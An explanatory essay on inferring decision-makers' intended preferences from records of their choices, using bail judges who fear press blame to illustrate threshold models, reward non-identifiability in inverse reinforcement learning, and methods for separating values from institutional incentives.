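# Recovering intended preferences from human decisions made under institutional incentives

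## What a record of decisions contains

Judges, doctors, examiners and public officials leave records of the cases they decide. For each case, these decision logs list some of what the decision-maker knew, what they chose and sometimes what happened next. Researchers and developers use the logs for imitation learning, which trains a model to predict what a human would decide. They also use them for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour a reward function (a numerical statement of goals) that the behaviour would maximise.

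Both methods treat decisions as evidence of what somebody wanted. But people who decide on behalf of institutions are also held accountable for their decisions. Voters can vote them out, managers count their cases, and newspapers print their mistakes. Recovering intended preferences means finding the weights that a decision was meant to give to different outcomes, and separating them from incentive artifacts, which are patterns that come from personal consequences for the decision-maker.

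### One bail decision

At a bail hearing in New York City, held shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant outright, set a sum the defendant must post to go free, or order detention. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared the city's judges with a predictive algorithm and reduced these options to two, release or not.

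The judge has the current charge, the defendant's criminal record and a recommendation from a six-item checklist, which includes whether the defendant has a phone and a local address. The judge also sees the defendant, including their demeanour and their clothes, usually the ones they were arrested in. The log that Kleinberg and colleagues used records the charge, the criminal record, the defendant's age and the decision, but not demeanour or clothes. Private information is whatever the decision-maker saw that the log omits, and not all of it is useful. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, separates unrecorded facts that bear on the case from noise, meaning irrelevant signals that judges pick up.

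From all this the judge forms a belief about how likely the defendant is to miss court. The decision also depends on how bad a missed court date is compared with weeks in jail for a person who would have turned up, which is a question of values.

Judges may also consider what could happen to them. In 1996 the Brooklyn judge Lorin Duckman lowered to $2,000 the bail of a man accused of contacting his girlfriend in breach of a protection order. The man had earlier beaten her. According to the New York news outlet City Limits, he posted bail and three weeks later killed her and himself. The mayor and the governor called for Duckman's removal. The state's judicial commission removed him the next year for more than a dozen instances of misconduct, which came up only after the bail decision had attracted tabloid coverage. Duckman thinks other judges must now fear being "Duckmanized". If one of them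 detains a similar defendant out of that fear, the log will show the charge, the criminal record and the detention, but not the judge's motive.

### The threshold model

A simple model puts the three ingredients together. Let p be the probability that the defendant fails to appear if released. Let c_R be the cost of releasing someone who then fails to appear, and c_D the cost of detaining someone who would have appeared. Correct decisions cost nothing. Release then has an expected cost of p × c_R, and detention has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_D. Release is the cheaper choice when

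p × c_R < (1 − p) × c_D,

which rearranges to

p < t, where t = c_D / (c_D + c_R).

The decision threshold t is the level of risk at which the judge switches from release to detention. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so multiplying both by ten does not change it.

Nagel, Neef and Schramm (1977), in *Decision Theory and the Pre-Trial Release Decision in Criminal Cases*, wrote the same rule in terms of the chance that the defendant appears in court. Their judge releases the defendant when that chance exceeds B/(A + B), which equals 1 − t. Here A is the cost of a needless detention and B is the cost of a missed court date.

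Suppose a judge thinks a missed court date is four times as bad as a needless detention. With c_R = 4 and c_D = 1, the threshold is 0.20. The judge releases a defendant with a 15% risk of missing court, because the expected loss is 0.60 for release and 0.85 for detention.

If the same judge also fears blame in the newspapers, and that blame adds 5 to the cost of a release that goes wrong, c_R rises to 9 and the threshold falls to 1/10. The judge now detains the defendant with the 15% risk, since release has an expected cost of 1.35. The judge's view of missed court dates and needless detentions has not changed. Yet a researcher who finds the threshold of 0.10 and calculates the cost ratio from c_R/c_D = (1 − t)/t will get 9 to 1. This ratio describes the judge's implied preferences, which are the weights that would make the recorded decisions look optimal, whatever actually produced them.

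Overestimating risk could also have produced these decisions. A colleague who also holds values of 4 to 1 and has no fear of blame, but estimates every risk at twice its true value, would see the 15% defendant as a 30% defendant and order detention. This colleague releases defendants when 2p is below 0.20, that is, when p is below 0.10.

| Judge | Own values, c_R to c_D | Blame added to c_R | Estimate of risk | Releases when true risk is below |
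|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fear of blame | 4 to 1 | 0 | accurate | 0.20 |
| Fears blame | 4 to 1 | 5 | accurate | 0.10 |
| Overestimates risk | 4 to 1 | 0 | double the truth | 0.10 |
| Severe by conviction | 9 to 1 | 0 | accurate | 0.10 |

The last three judges would leave identical logs, so a model trained to imitate any of them would learn the same rule. But one judge would need protection from the press, another would need better statistics, and the severe judge would need perhaps nothing, or perhaps an argument about values.

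Nagel and colleagues saw part of this difficulty. They pointed out that a judge who releases one of two defendants may require a 75% chance of appearance or only a 25% chance, depending on how likely the judge thought each defendant was to appear. They concluded that behaviour alone cannot reveal the threshold. Their informal argument resembles later impossibility results about inferring values from decisions.

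Researchers can get around the problem by making assumptions. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) assumes that magistrates act rationally and weigh the costs of cash bail against the costs of missed court dates. If that is right, estimates of the two costs describe what magistrates care about. If magistrates also fear bad publicity, the estimates will reflect that fear too. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) likewise treat a judge's threshold as a preference for release, but they note that this could mislead if judges pursue aims that the law does not permit.

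### What "intended" can mean

Calling the fearful judge's extra caution an artifact requires a standard of what was intended. That standard could be the legal mandate (the aims the institution has set), the decision-maker's own values as they would apply them if they faced no personal consequences, or what the public wants from the decision.

In most of the United States, bail judges weigh both the risk that a defendant will miss court and the risk of a new offence. The law in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, for example, directs judges to minimise both. But during the period that the main studies of New York City cover, November 2008 to November 2013, judges there could consider only flight risk. Under the state's bail statute, *Application for recognizance or bail* (Justia's 2010 text), the court must consider the control "necessary to secure his court attendance".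 The statute then lists what to take into account, including the defendant's employment, family ties, criminal record and past attendance. Court attendance has been at the core of the state's bail law for decades, according to the Center for Court Innovation's *One Year Bail Reform NYS* (2021).

A veteran judge, speaking anonymously to City Limits, described a kind of defendant for whom the three meanings conflict. Everything suggests that this person will return to court. The record also suggests another crime, probably a petty one, though the judge cannot rule out that somebody will get hurt next time. The mandate points to release, but the judge's own values might point to detention if the judge cares about the possible victim. As for the public, the Bronx judge Jeffrey Zimmerman wrote in *‘A Confusing Mess’*, a 2023 bail opinion, that New Yorkers "justifiably, but incorrectly" assume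 that bail exists to protect the community.

"What the public wants" is ambiguous. It could mean the safety people demand, or the policy that would leave people best off after counting all the costs, including those to defendants. These two readings could support opposite decisions about the same defendant. In *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, Yang (2017) tried to count some of these costs and found that pretrial detention was producing large social losses. Yang also argued that detaining people based on risk alone can be bad policy, because the costs and benefits of detention differ across defendants.

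Practice seems to have drifted from the mandate. City Limits concluded that New York judges probably considered public safety informally. The bar association NYCLA describes a report which argued that judges often set bail at sums defendants could not possibly pay, as a "form of sub rosa preventive detention". Whether such a detention is an incentive artifact depends on the standard. It departs from the mandate whatever the motive, but by the judge's own values it is an artifact only if the judge acted out of fear of the headline and not out of concern for the victim. The log does not show which motive drove the decision either.

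The mandate does not supply the missing number either. New York's statute defined which outcome counted and listed factors for predicting it, but did not specify how many needless detentions one missed court date was worth. A judge using a ratio of 4 to 1 and a judge using 9 to 1 could both claim to be following it. Later amendments made even the list of factors harder to interpret. By 2023, as Zimmerman complained, judges had to consider a defendant's history with firearms even though the sole purpose of bail was still to ensure return to court. Zimmerman could reconcile the two only by supposing that the legislature thinks dangerous people are less likely to come back.

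### Kinds of incentive

Bail judges fear blame above all, but people who decide for institutions face several kinds of personal consequence:

- Blame for visible errors: a release that ends in violence can reach the front page, while a needless detention rarely does.
- Re-election: a judge who faces voters has reason to avoid decisions that an opponent could use in a campaign.
- Quotas and time limits: an official who must close a certain number of cases gains from whichever decision is quicker.
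- Pay: a doctor who earns a fee for each procedure gains from recommending the procedure.
- Liability: a doctor who fears a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis may order tests that the patient does not need.
- Dismissal: an official whom a superior can fire has reason to decide as the superior would.

Incentives do not all affect the threshold in the same way. Blame adds to the loss a judge faces from an error, but it moves the threshold only if it changes the ratio between the losses from the two errors. Judges can be blamed for harshness too. City Limits mentions Henry Bauer, a judge in Troy, New York, who lost his post in 2004 over $25,000 bail for a defendant accused of stealing cigarettes. If blame added 4 to the loss from a bad release and 1 to the loss from a needless detention, the judge with values of 4 to 1 would face losses of 8 and 2, and the threshold would stay at 0.20. However,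 the press is much more likely to attack low bail than high bail.

Some incentives apply to a choice regardless of its outcome. Suppose each detention creates extra work for the judge, which the judge weighs at k. The judge now releases when p is below (c_D + k)/(c_D + c_R). With values of 4 to 1 and k = 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.30. A researcher who ignored the extra work would infer values of about 2.3 to 1 and conclude that the judge's values are more lenient than they are.

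Time pressure can also make the estimate of risk itself less accurate, which makes decisions worse without biasing them in any particular direction. Michigan Public (2025) reported that officials have pressed US immigration judges to move faster, including by reviewing asylum cases without hearings.

The immigration judges whom the Trump administration fired in New York on 1 December 2025 had granted asylum 85.5% of the time on average, more than 20 percentage points above the city's average before Trump took office (Schuettler, 2025, *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates*). Arwen Swink, whom the administration fired from a San Francisco court the same month, said in OPB's *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges than it did a year ago* (2026) that the firings are a warning to the remaining judges not to follow the law or their conscience.

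The administration responds that judges had been too lenient under President Biden, which would mean that the older decisions are distorted and the new pressure corrects the distortion. Grant rates cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which log reflects the law. Dismissals also give the remaining judges something to fear and change who is deciding, and a fall in the grant rate could come from either effect.

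### Who hears the case, and whose outcome anyone sees

Two features of decision logs shape nearly all the research on them. One is quasi-random assignment, in which cases go to decision-makers by rota or chance, so that each receives a comparable mix. In New York, which judge hears a bail case depends largely on who is working in the courtroom that day. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, checked whether this assignment is quasi-random in 569,265 cases before 265 judges. Leniency is how often a judge grants the favourable option compared with colleagues who hear similar cases, and they measured it by the release rate in each judge's other cases. They then tested whether defendants' characteristics predicted their judge's leniency within the same courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year. The results support treating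 the assignment as random within those groups.

Where assignment works this way, a gap in release rates must come from the judges, since the cases are alike on average. Kleinberg and colleagues sorted New York's judges into five groups by leniency and found that the most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants and the strictest fifth about 61%. A strict judge may be one who dreads missed court dates, dreads bad press or overestimates risk, as in the table above, so leniency doesn't measure values. It doesn't measure skill either, meaning how accurately a judge tells apart the cases that call for different decisions, because two judges with the same release rate can release quite different people. Comparing judges also reveals only what differs between them. If every judge in the city fears the same tabloid equally, the fear shifts all their thresholds together and no comparison among them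 will show it.

The other feature is the problem of selective labels, which means that the log contains outcomes only for cases decided one way. A clerk can record whether a released defendant comes to court, but not whether a detained defendant would have come. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) describes the same gap in medicine and hiring. A hospital learns from a stress test whether a patient had a heart attack, but only if a doctor ordered the test, and a firm sees how long an employee stays only if it hired that person.

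In the New York data, judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those failed to appear. If the judges had released everyone, the failure rate would have been between 11%, if all the detained defendants had come to court, and 38%, if none had. Without further assumptions the rate is only partially identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would only narrow it to a range.

The log also lacks outcomes for the defendants whom a judge detains only out of fear of blame. The fearful judge in the example detains everyone whose risk lies between 0.10 and 0.20, but would release them all if blame were no concern. Nagel and colleagues traced the fear itself to these missing outcomes. They wrote that a judge is embarrassed when a released defendant fails to appear, but no one knows for sure whether a detained defendant would have appeared.

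## What decisions alone can reveal

In the best possible log of decisions by the judge who fears blame, the number of cases is unlimited, the judge estimates every risk correctly, and the researcher can calculate the same risks. The judge switches from release to detention at a risk of 0.10, which implies that the judge treats a missed court date as nine times as bad as detaining someone who would have appeared. The researcher wants to know how much of that ratio comes from the judge's own view of missed court dates and how much from fear of newspaper coverage.

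Let v be the cost that the judge's own values place on a missed court date, and b the blame that would follow one. Measure both in needless detentions, so that c_D = 1. The judge releases a defendant when

p × (v + b) < 1 − p.

Only the sum of v and b enters this comparison, so moving any amount from b to v leaves every decision unchanged, whatever the defendant's risk. We can therefore infer from the log that the sum is 9, but not how it is divided between v and b. The pairs (4, 5), (9, 0) and (1, 8) all fit perfectly, and more cases would not help us choose between them, because all three predict the same decisions.

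They differ only in what they predict if blame disappears:

| Own values, v | Blame, b | Threshold with blame | Threshold without blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If the court stopped publishing judges' names, a defendant with a 30% risk of missing court would go free under the last pair and stay in jail under the other two.

The log partially identifies the judge's own values if blame can only make a bad release worse for the judge, because then b is at least zero and v is at most 9. This limit fails if the press also attacks needless detentions. If those attacks add 1 to c_D, a judge whose own ratio is 18 to 1 has an implied ratio of 18/2, which is again 9.

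### When one decision leads to the next

The bail example treats each decision as separate, but a release that goes wrong may bring reporters to the courtroom, and the judge then hears the next cases under scrutiny. Economists study such linked decisions using dynamic discrete choice, and machine-learning researchers use inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they have converged on nearly the same mathematics.

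In the shared model, a person in state s chooses an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The next state s′ then follows with probability P(s′ | s, a). A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, says how much the person cares about later rewards. The total value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Real people do not always make the same choice in the same recorded state. Both fields therefore use a soft-optimal choice formula, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. With the amount of randomness set to 1, the probability of choosing a in state s is

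π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′),

where the sum runs over all the available actions, and V(s) is the logarithm of that same sum.

Economists and machine-learning researchers explain the randomness in people's choices differently. Economists suppose that people always pick their best option but see something the log omits, which works like a random bonus on each option. Machine-learning researchers model the person as getting a small reward for being unpredictable. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts produce the same choice probabilities when their scales match. So if a judge treats two defendants who look identical in the log differently, an outsider cannot tell from the log whether the judge saw a relevant difference or decided partly at random.

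Taking logarithms of the choice formula gives

log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

Behaviour reveals the differences between the values of actions in a state, but not the values themselves. With two actions, each state has one such difference, but the reward function has two unknown numbers for that state, one per action.

The theorem on reward identifiability describes what remains open. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, known as a potential, and define a new reward

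r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′).

The new reward produces the same choices as the old one. Kang proves this by showing that under r̃, every Q(s, a) rises by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in that state and so cancels out of the choice formula. Conversely, two rewards that produce the same choices under the same P and β must differ by a potential in this way, a result Kang credits to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues (2021). Choices therefore identify rewards only up to a state-dependent potential.

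A potential can hide the kind of incentive that matters for officials. Suppose a judge's court is either quiet or under scrutiny. Each release in a quiet period has a 10% chance of bringing scrutiny in the next period. Detentions never bring scrutiny, and scrutiny always ends after one period. Let β be 0.9, and suppose that in the log the judge releases half of all defendants in each state.

One explanation is that the judge is indifferent to everything and chooses at random, so r is zero everywhere. Another is that the judge gains 0.9 from every release in a quiet period but loses 10 in every period of scrutiny. The expected future loss from a release is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9, which cancels the gain. The two explanations differ by a potential of 0 for the quiet state and −10 for scrutiny. If the court bars reporters, so that a release can no longer bring scrutiny, the indifferent judge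 will still release half of the defendants in quiet periods, while the judge who dislikes scrutiny will release about 71%.

Rawat and Rust make the same point in general terms. Rewards that fit behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour once the environment changes. In an extreme case they mention, the researcher sets the reward of each action to log π(a | s), which fits perfectly but only restates how often the person chose each action.

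What decisions alone reveal is enough for some purposes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that any of the equivalent rewards, including log π, gives the right difference in value between two policies, as long as P and β stay the same. A hospital can therefore ignore the potential if it only wants to rank two treatment rules by its doctors' present reward, but a court has to account for it to learn what its judges would do without the press.

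### Choosing one reward from many

Researchers have to add an assumption to single out one reward function. Economists usually pick an anchor action in each state and assume that its reward is known, often zero. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, whose cost the researcher supplies. Kang shows that subtraction then recovers every other reward, because the choice probabilities give the gaps in value between actions and the anchor's known reward gives the level of V in each state.

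Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards, and possibly wrong predictions, even when the model fits perfectly. Kang is right if the aim is to describe behaviour, but Rawat and Rust's warning matters more if the aim is to recover values. In the scrutiny example, a researcher might naturally set the reward of detention to zero in both states, which would automatically select the indifferent judge. This assumption rules out a dread of scrutiny, so if the judge does dread it, the researcher will predict a release rate of 50% after the reporters leave, when the correct figure is 71%.

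In some settings, it is easier to justify an assumption about the reward of one action. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction, who can stop at any point. A reader who stops plausibly gets nothing more from the story. An official usually has no comparable option, because refusing to decide also has consequences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* loosens this requirement by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state instead of the reward of one action. In medicine, for example, a researcher could take that average from separate data on how patients fared under standard care. But this helps only if the doctor's reward consists entirely of patients' outcomes, which is not the case for a doctor who fears lawsuits.

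Machine-learning researchers often use another method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They train a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a model's, and train the model to produce behaviour that the classifier can't distinguish from the expert's. They build the classifier's score from a reward that depends only on the state and a potential, hoping that training will separate the two. According to Kang, this recovers the reward only if the true reward ignores actions, each action has only one possible result, the transitions connect and cover the states suitably, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns. Rawat and Rust note that the conditions on rewards and results rarely hold in economic applications. They look even less suitable for officials, because a reward that ignores actions can't include the blame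 a judge receives for signing a release, and nobody knows for certain what a released defendant will do.

Observing the same person in two environments can also remove the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that such observations identify rewards up to a constant if the transition probabilities differ enough between the environments. Barring reporters from the court would change these probabilities enough to distinguish the two judges in the example.

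But even recovering r exactly is not enough to recover intended preferences. The scrutiny example was favourable because the log recorded scrutiny as a separate state, so the judge's dread of it had its own entry in the reward function. If blame instead arrives together with the missed court date, the reward for that event is a single number that includes v + b.

All these methods also need an assumption about beliefs. Researchers usually assume that people know the true probabilities of the outcomes of their actions. Where the reward is known, researchers can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust use the example of professional tennis players, whose reward is winning the game, so their choice of serve can be used to estimate how effective they think each serve is. Researchers don't have such a clear account of what a bail judge is trying to achieve.

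### Goals and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the more general problem in which the decision-maker may not be even roughly rational. They split a person into a reward function R, which contains the person's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and tries to work out both parts.

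Their first result is that behaviour does not restrict the reward, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores its goals and always produces the observed behaviour. Unlike the ambiguity about potentials, this ambiguity may remain even when the observer watches the person in more environments, since a planner can be irrational in a different way in each.

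Letting an AI system act on the inferred reward could have serious consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the system follows, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function consistent with the behaviour it has observed. Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves and the best achievable result.

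A fearful judge is not irrational, since avoiding blame may be a sensible way to keep a job. But if the reward function R is to contain only the intended preferences, the fear has to be modeled as part of the planner, alongside the biases, and the theorem applies. If a researcher puts the fear into R instead, R mixes values with incentives.

The usual response to results of this kind is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Several absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be. Applied to the bail judge, they are:

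- The judge has no goals, and the planner simply outputs the judge's actual decisions.
- The judge's only goal is to make exactly the decisions in the log, and pursues it perfectly.
- The judge's only goal is to avoid making those decisions, and the planner always picks the worst available action.

A program can build each of these from any other explanation by computing the behaviour that explanation implies and adding a few lines, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise instead of maximise also turns any explanation, including the correct one, into another that is nearly as simple and implies the same behaviour. For example, a judge who wants defendants to return to court and is fairly good at arranging it makes the same decisions as one who wants them to abscond and is equally bad at arranging that.

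These proofs depend on the programming language, because a contrived language could give the correct explanation a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They also conjecture that the correct explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that the strength of real biases varies from one situation to another, and that a full account of a person would have to include these details. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

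The bail example does not depend on the conjecture, which may be hard to settle. Among (4, 5), (9, 0) and (1, 8), the simplest description is (9, 0), because it leaves out blame. A preference for simplicity would therefore tend to count every incentive as a value.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions that observation alone cannot supply, about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They call these normative assumptions. They point out that people routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. On their account, people can do this only because they already share such assumptions.

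### Writing the bias into the model

If assumptions are unavoidable, perhaps psychology can provide them. Researchers know a good deal about the errors people make, and could build them into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this for false beliefs and temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*.

Evans and colleagues simulate people walking around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. They model temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the bias, so nearby rewards count heavily. One character heads for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and gives in. Another foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. Their program calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, bias and random noise are, given the route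 a person takes.

In one test, a person chose donuts twice and the cafe once. Under a standard model, these choices mean that the person prefers donuts and the cafe visit is noise. The model that includes temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the person really prefers the cafe. In a separate experiment with 120 people, participants who saw similar routes also rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation.

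So explicit models can reverse a naive conclusion. But a probability of 0.59 is close to even, and it rises if the researchers assume in advance that high noise is less likely. The participants' agreement suggests that people share the model's assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann would expect, but it doesn't establish that those assumptions are true. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a few actions often fail to identify a single set of preferences.

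The method also benefits from the way the donut shop's pull varies with distance, which the model specifies, while the person's underlying preference for donuts stays the same. The bail log has no such variation. Suppose that a researcher adds a constant term for blame to a model of the fearful judge, and starts out thinking that (4, 5) is twice as likely as (9, 0). Both pairs predict every decision equally well, so after a million cases (4, 5) will still be exactly twice as likely, and the researcher's starting opinion will look like a finding.

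### Why close calls are informative

Despite these negative results, logs of decisions between two options can reveal the total trade-off very precisely. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) analyse this in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* under the name inverse decision theory, an approach that earlier researchers had proposed for doctors' treatment decisions.

A binary decision has four possible outcomes, and each could have its own loss. Laidlaw and Russell prove that a single number c, the decision threshold, is enough to predict decisions. It reflects the trade-off between wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act.

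Easy cases reveal little about c. No one would quarantine a traveller who has a perfectly accurate negative test, so that decision cannot distinguish a person who prizes public health from one who prizes freedom of movement. These two people may disagree if the traveller has some symptoms and no test result. In general, if the right answer is always certain, every risk is either 0 or 1, and the threshold could lie anywhere in between. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then locate the threshold reliably, however many decisions it uses.

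With uncertain cases, the researcher calculates the risk in each case and looks for the level at which decisions switch. To place the threshold within ε of the truth, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions. Here p_c measures how densely cases cluster around the threshold, so that a random case has a chance of at least p_c × ε of falling just above it, within ε, and the same chance of falling just below. The formula has a simple explanation. The researcher needs at least one case in each of these two narrow bands, and the chance of having none in a given band after m cases is at most exp(−p_c ε m). Requiring the two chances to add up to no more than δ gives the result.

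Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the fearful judge's threshold to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If 2% of cases fall in each band, 185 decisions are enough, but the number rises to 3,689 if only 0.1% do. An error of 0.01 still matters for the cost ratio, since thresholds of 0.09 and 0.11 correspond to ratios of about 10.1 and 8.1. Laidlaw and Russell also show that, in the worst case, no method could need substantially fewer decisions.

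The analysis covers some kinds of imperfect decision-maker. For example, an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the researcher knows which information the doctor uses, and the doctor makes the best use of it, the same formula applies with risks recalculated from that information alone. This also requires that changing c shift the doctor's decisions in only one direction. If the researcher does not know what the doctor ignores, recovering the preferences requires a further condition on how the candidate rules differ from one another. The number of decisions needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error takes roughly four times as many cases. That number also grows as the rules the researcher considers become more flexible.

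The model allows only a limited form of imperfection. The doctor may overlook information but must judge risk correctly from the rest, so the model excludes someone who estimates every risk at twice its correct value. Laidlaw and Russell show that a vaguer assumption, that the person's decisions are merely close to the best possible, would not identify c even with unlimited data. They also assume that the researcher knows the true distribution of cases and correct decisions, though they admit this is rarely true in practice.

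Incentives are a separate problem that more cases can't solve. The method recovers whatever loss the person actually minimises. For the fearful judge, that is 9 to 1 with the blame included, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of this combined loss more precise. Laidlaw and Russell suggest checking whether emergency doctors' trade-offs match medical guidelines. A finding that doctors treat more readily than the guidelines advise could mean that they disagree with the guidelines, or that they agree but fear being sued.

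The same applies to their proposed test of fairness, which estimates c separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance. A gap between the groups would show that the doctor applies different standards to them, but not whether the doctor cares less about one group or the hospital's finances penalise treating it. A researcher who knew from other evidence that the doctor values both groups equally could attribute the gap to the incentive. Otherwise, the natural way to separate these explanations is to compare decisions across different levels of the incentive.

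### Extrapolating to zero blame

Suppose that press attention varies, and that a researcher can measure it on a scale z. Blame adds 5z to c_R, though the researcher does not know the 5. When z = 1, the judge's decisions imply a ratio of 9 to 1. When z = 2, they imply 14 to 1, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.067. If the implied ratio is v + kz, the two observations give

v + k = 9 and v + 2k = 14.

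Subtracting one from the other gives k = 5, and so v = 4. A straight line through the two points reaches 4 at z = 0, so 4 is the ratio the judge would apply with no blame. Of the three pairs, only (4, 5) fits both points.

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) reach a similar view about the data such inferences need in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people choose routes and daily activities. To assess whether a model has recovered what travellers value, researchers need interventions, or test data for which they already know the true preferences. Accurate predictions of new trips are not enough to show this.

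The calculation for the judge relies on four assumptions, and each can fail without leaving any trace in the two observations.

The judge's own values must be the same at both levels of press attention. Reporters may prefer cases with vulnerable victims, in which the judge also thinks a missed court date matters more. If v is 6 when z = 1 and 8 when z = 2, and blame adds only 3z, the implied ratios are again 9 and 14. A researcher who assumes v is constant will report a value of 4, which is lower than both true values.

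The judge's beliefs must not change either. Heavy coverage of crimes by released defendants might lead the judge to overestimate risk. Suppose blame stays the same as attention rises, so the judge still detains anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 0.10. If the judge now overestimates every risk by half, the judge will detain anyone whose true risk exceeds 0.067, and the implied ratio will be 14. The researcher would wrongly conclude that blame had grown stronger, when the judge's risk estimates had become less accurate.

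The researcher must also measure the incentive on a scale with a true zero. Suppose a missed court date brings the judge 2 units of blame from colleagues even when no reporter is present. If the judge's own value is 2 and total blame is 2 + 5z, the line still reaches 4 at z = 0, but half of that 4 is blame. Without a true zero, comparing levels of pressure shows only how much the pressure changed, not how much there was to begin with.

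Finally, the estimate of v assumes that blame rises linearly with press attention. If blame rises with the square of press attention, the same two observations give v = 7.3. If it levels off, following the logarithm of 1 + z, they give about 0.5. A third observation at z = 3 would help to distinguish these cases, since the linear form predicts a ratio of 19, the square about 22.3 and the logarithm about 17.5. But even a perfect line through z = 1, 2 and 3 does not guarantee that blame follows the same line between 1 and 0. The best remedy is to observe decisions at z = 0, though real changes in elections, pay or liability seldom reach zero. At that point the implied ratio equals v, whatever the shape of the curve. Applying that value elsewhere still requires the assumptions about stable values and beliefs.

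### People whose choices do not change

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, take a different approach that needs neither a scale nor a straight line. They study choices that depend on a feature of the situation that should not matter, such as which option is the default. They call this feature a frame, and they infer preferences from people who would choose the same thing under either frame.

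In their example, an internet company asks customers whether it may use their data. When customers must opt in, 40% allow it. When they must opt out, 65% do. Nobody sees the same customer under both policies, but Goldin and Reck infer preferences from choices made against the default: the 40% who opted in want to share their data, and the 35% who opted out want privacy. The remaining 25% follow whichever default applies. Among the 75% whose choices would not change, 53% (40 out of 75) prefer sharing. In the whole population, the share who prefer sharing must lie between 40% and 65%, depending on what the other 25% want.

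The method rests on four assumptions:

- The frame does not change what people prefer.
- Which frame people face is unrelated to how they would choose, as when the company assigns them at random.
- People who choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
- The frame never pushes anyone in the opposite direction from everyone else.

Researchers need more than the decisions themselves to learn what people influenced by the frame prefer. They can assume that these people resemble others with similar recorded characteristics, or use something that makes people more susceptible to the frame without changing their preferences, such as time pressure. Goldin and Reck applied their methods to enrolment in employers' pension plans and concluded that, under plausible assumptions, most employees prefer to enrol.

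Whether fear of blame counts as a frame is partly a matter of definition, because a frame is assumed to leave preferences unchanged. Goldin and Reck say that the season is not a frame for a person who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, because the weather changes which one the person wants. But they allow a frame to make an option mentally harder to choose, as long as it does not affect which option the person would prefer to end up with. Blame for signing a release resembles such a frame if "preference" means how the judge would like the case to turn out. If the judge's objectives include keeping the job, press attention is more like the weather, because it changes which decision the judge prefers. Treating an incentive as a frame therefore requires first deciding that personal consequences do not belong among the preferences, which is a normative assumption of the kind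 that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Even with that decision made, the direction of the pressure matters. Opt-in and opt-out defaults push people in opposite directions, so a choice against either default is informative, whereas low and high press attention both push a judge towards detention. The judge whose own values are 4 to 1 will detain a defendant with a 15% risk at both z = 1 and z = 2, but would release the same person if there were no blame. The decision is consistent but still contradicts the judge's values. Only releases reveal anything about those values here. A judge who releases a defendant with a 9.9% risk despite the press must have a threshold of at least 0.099 without it, so the judge's own ratio is at most about 9 to 1, which is nearly the same limit that a single log already gave.

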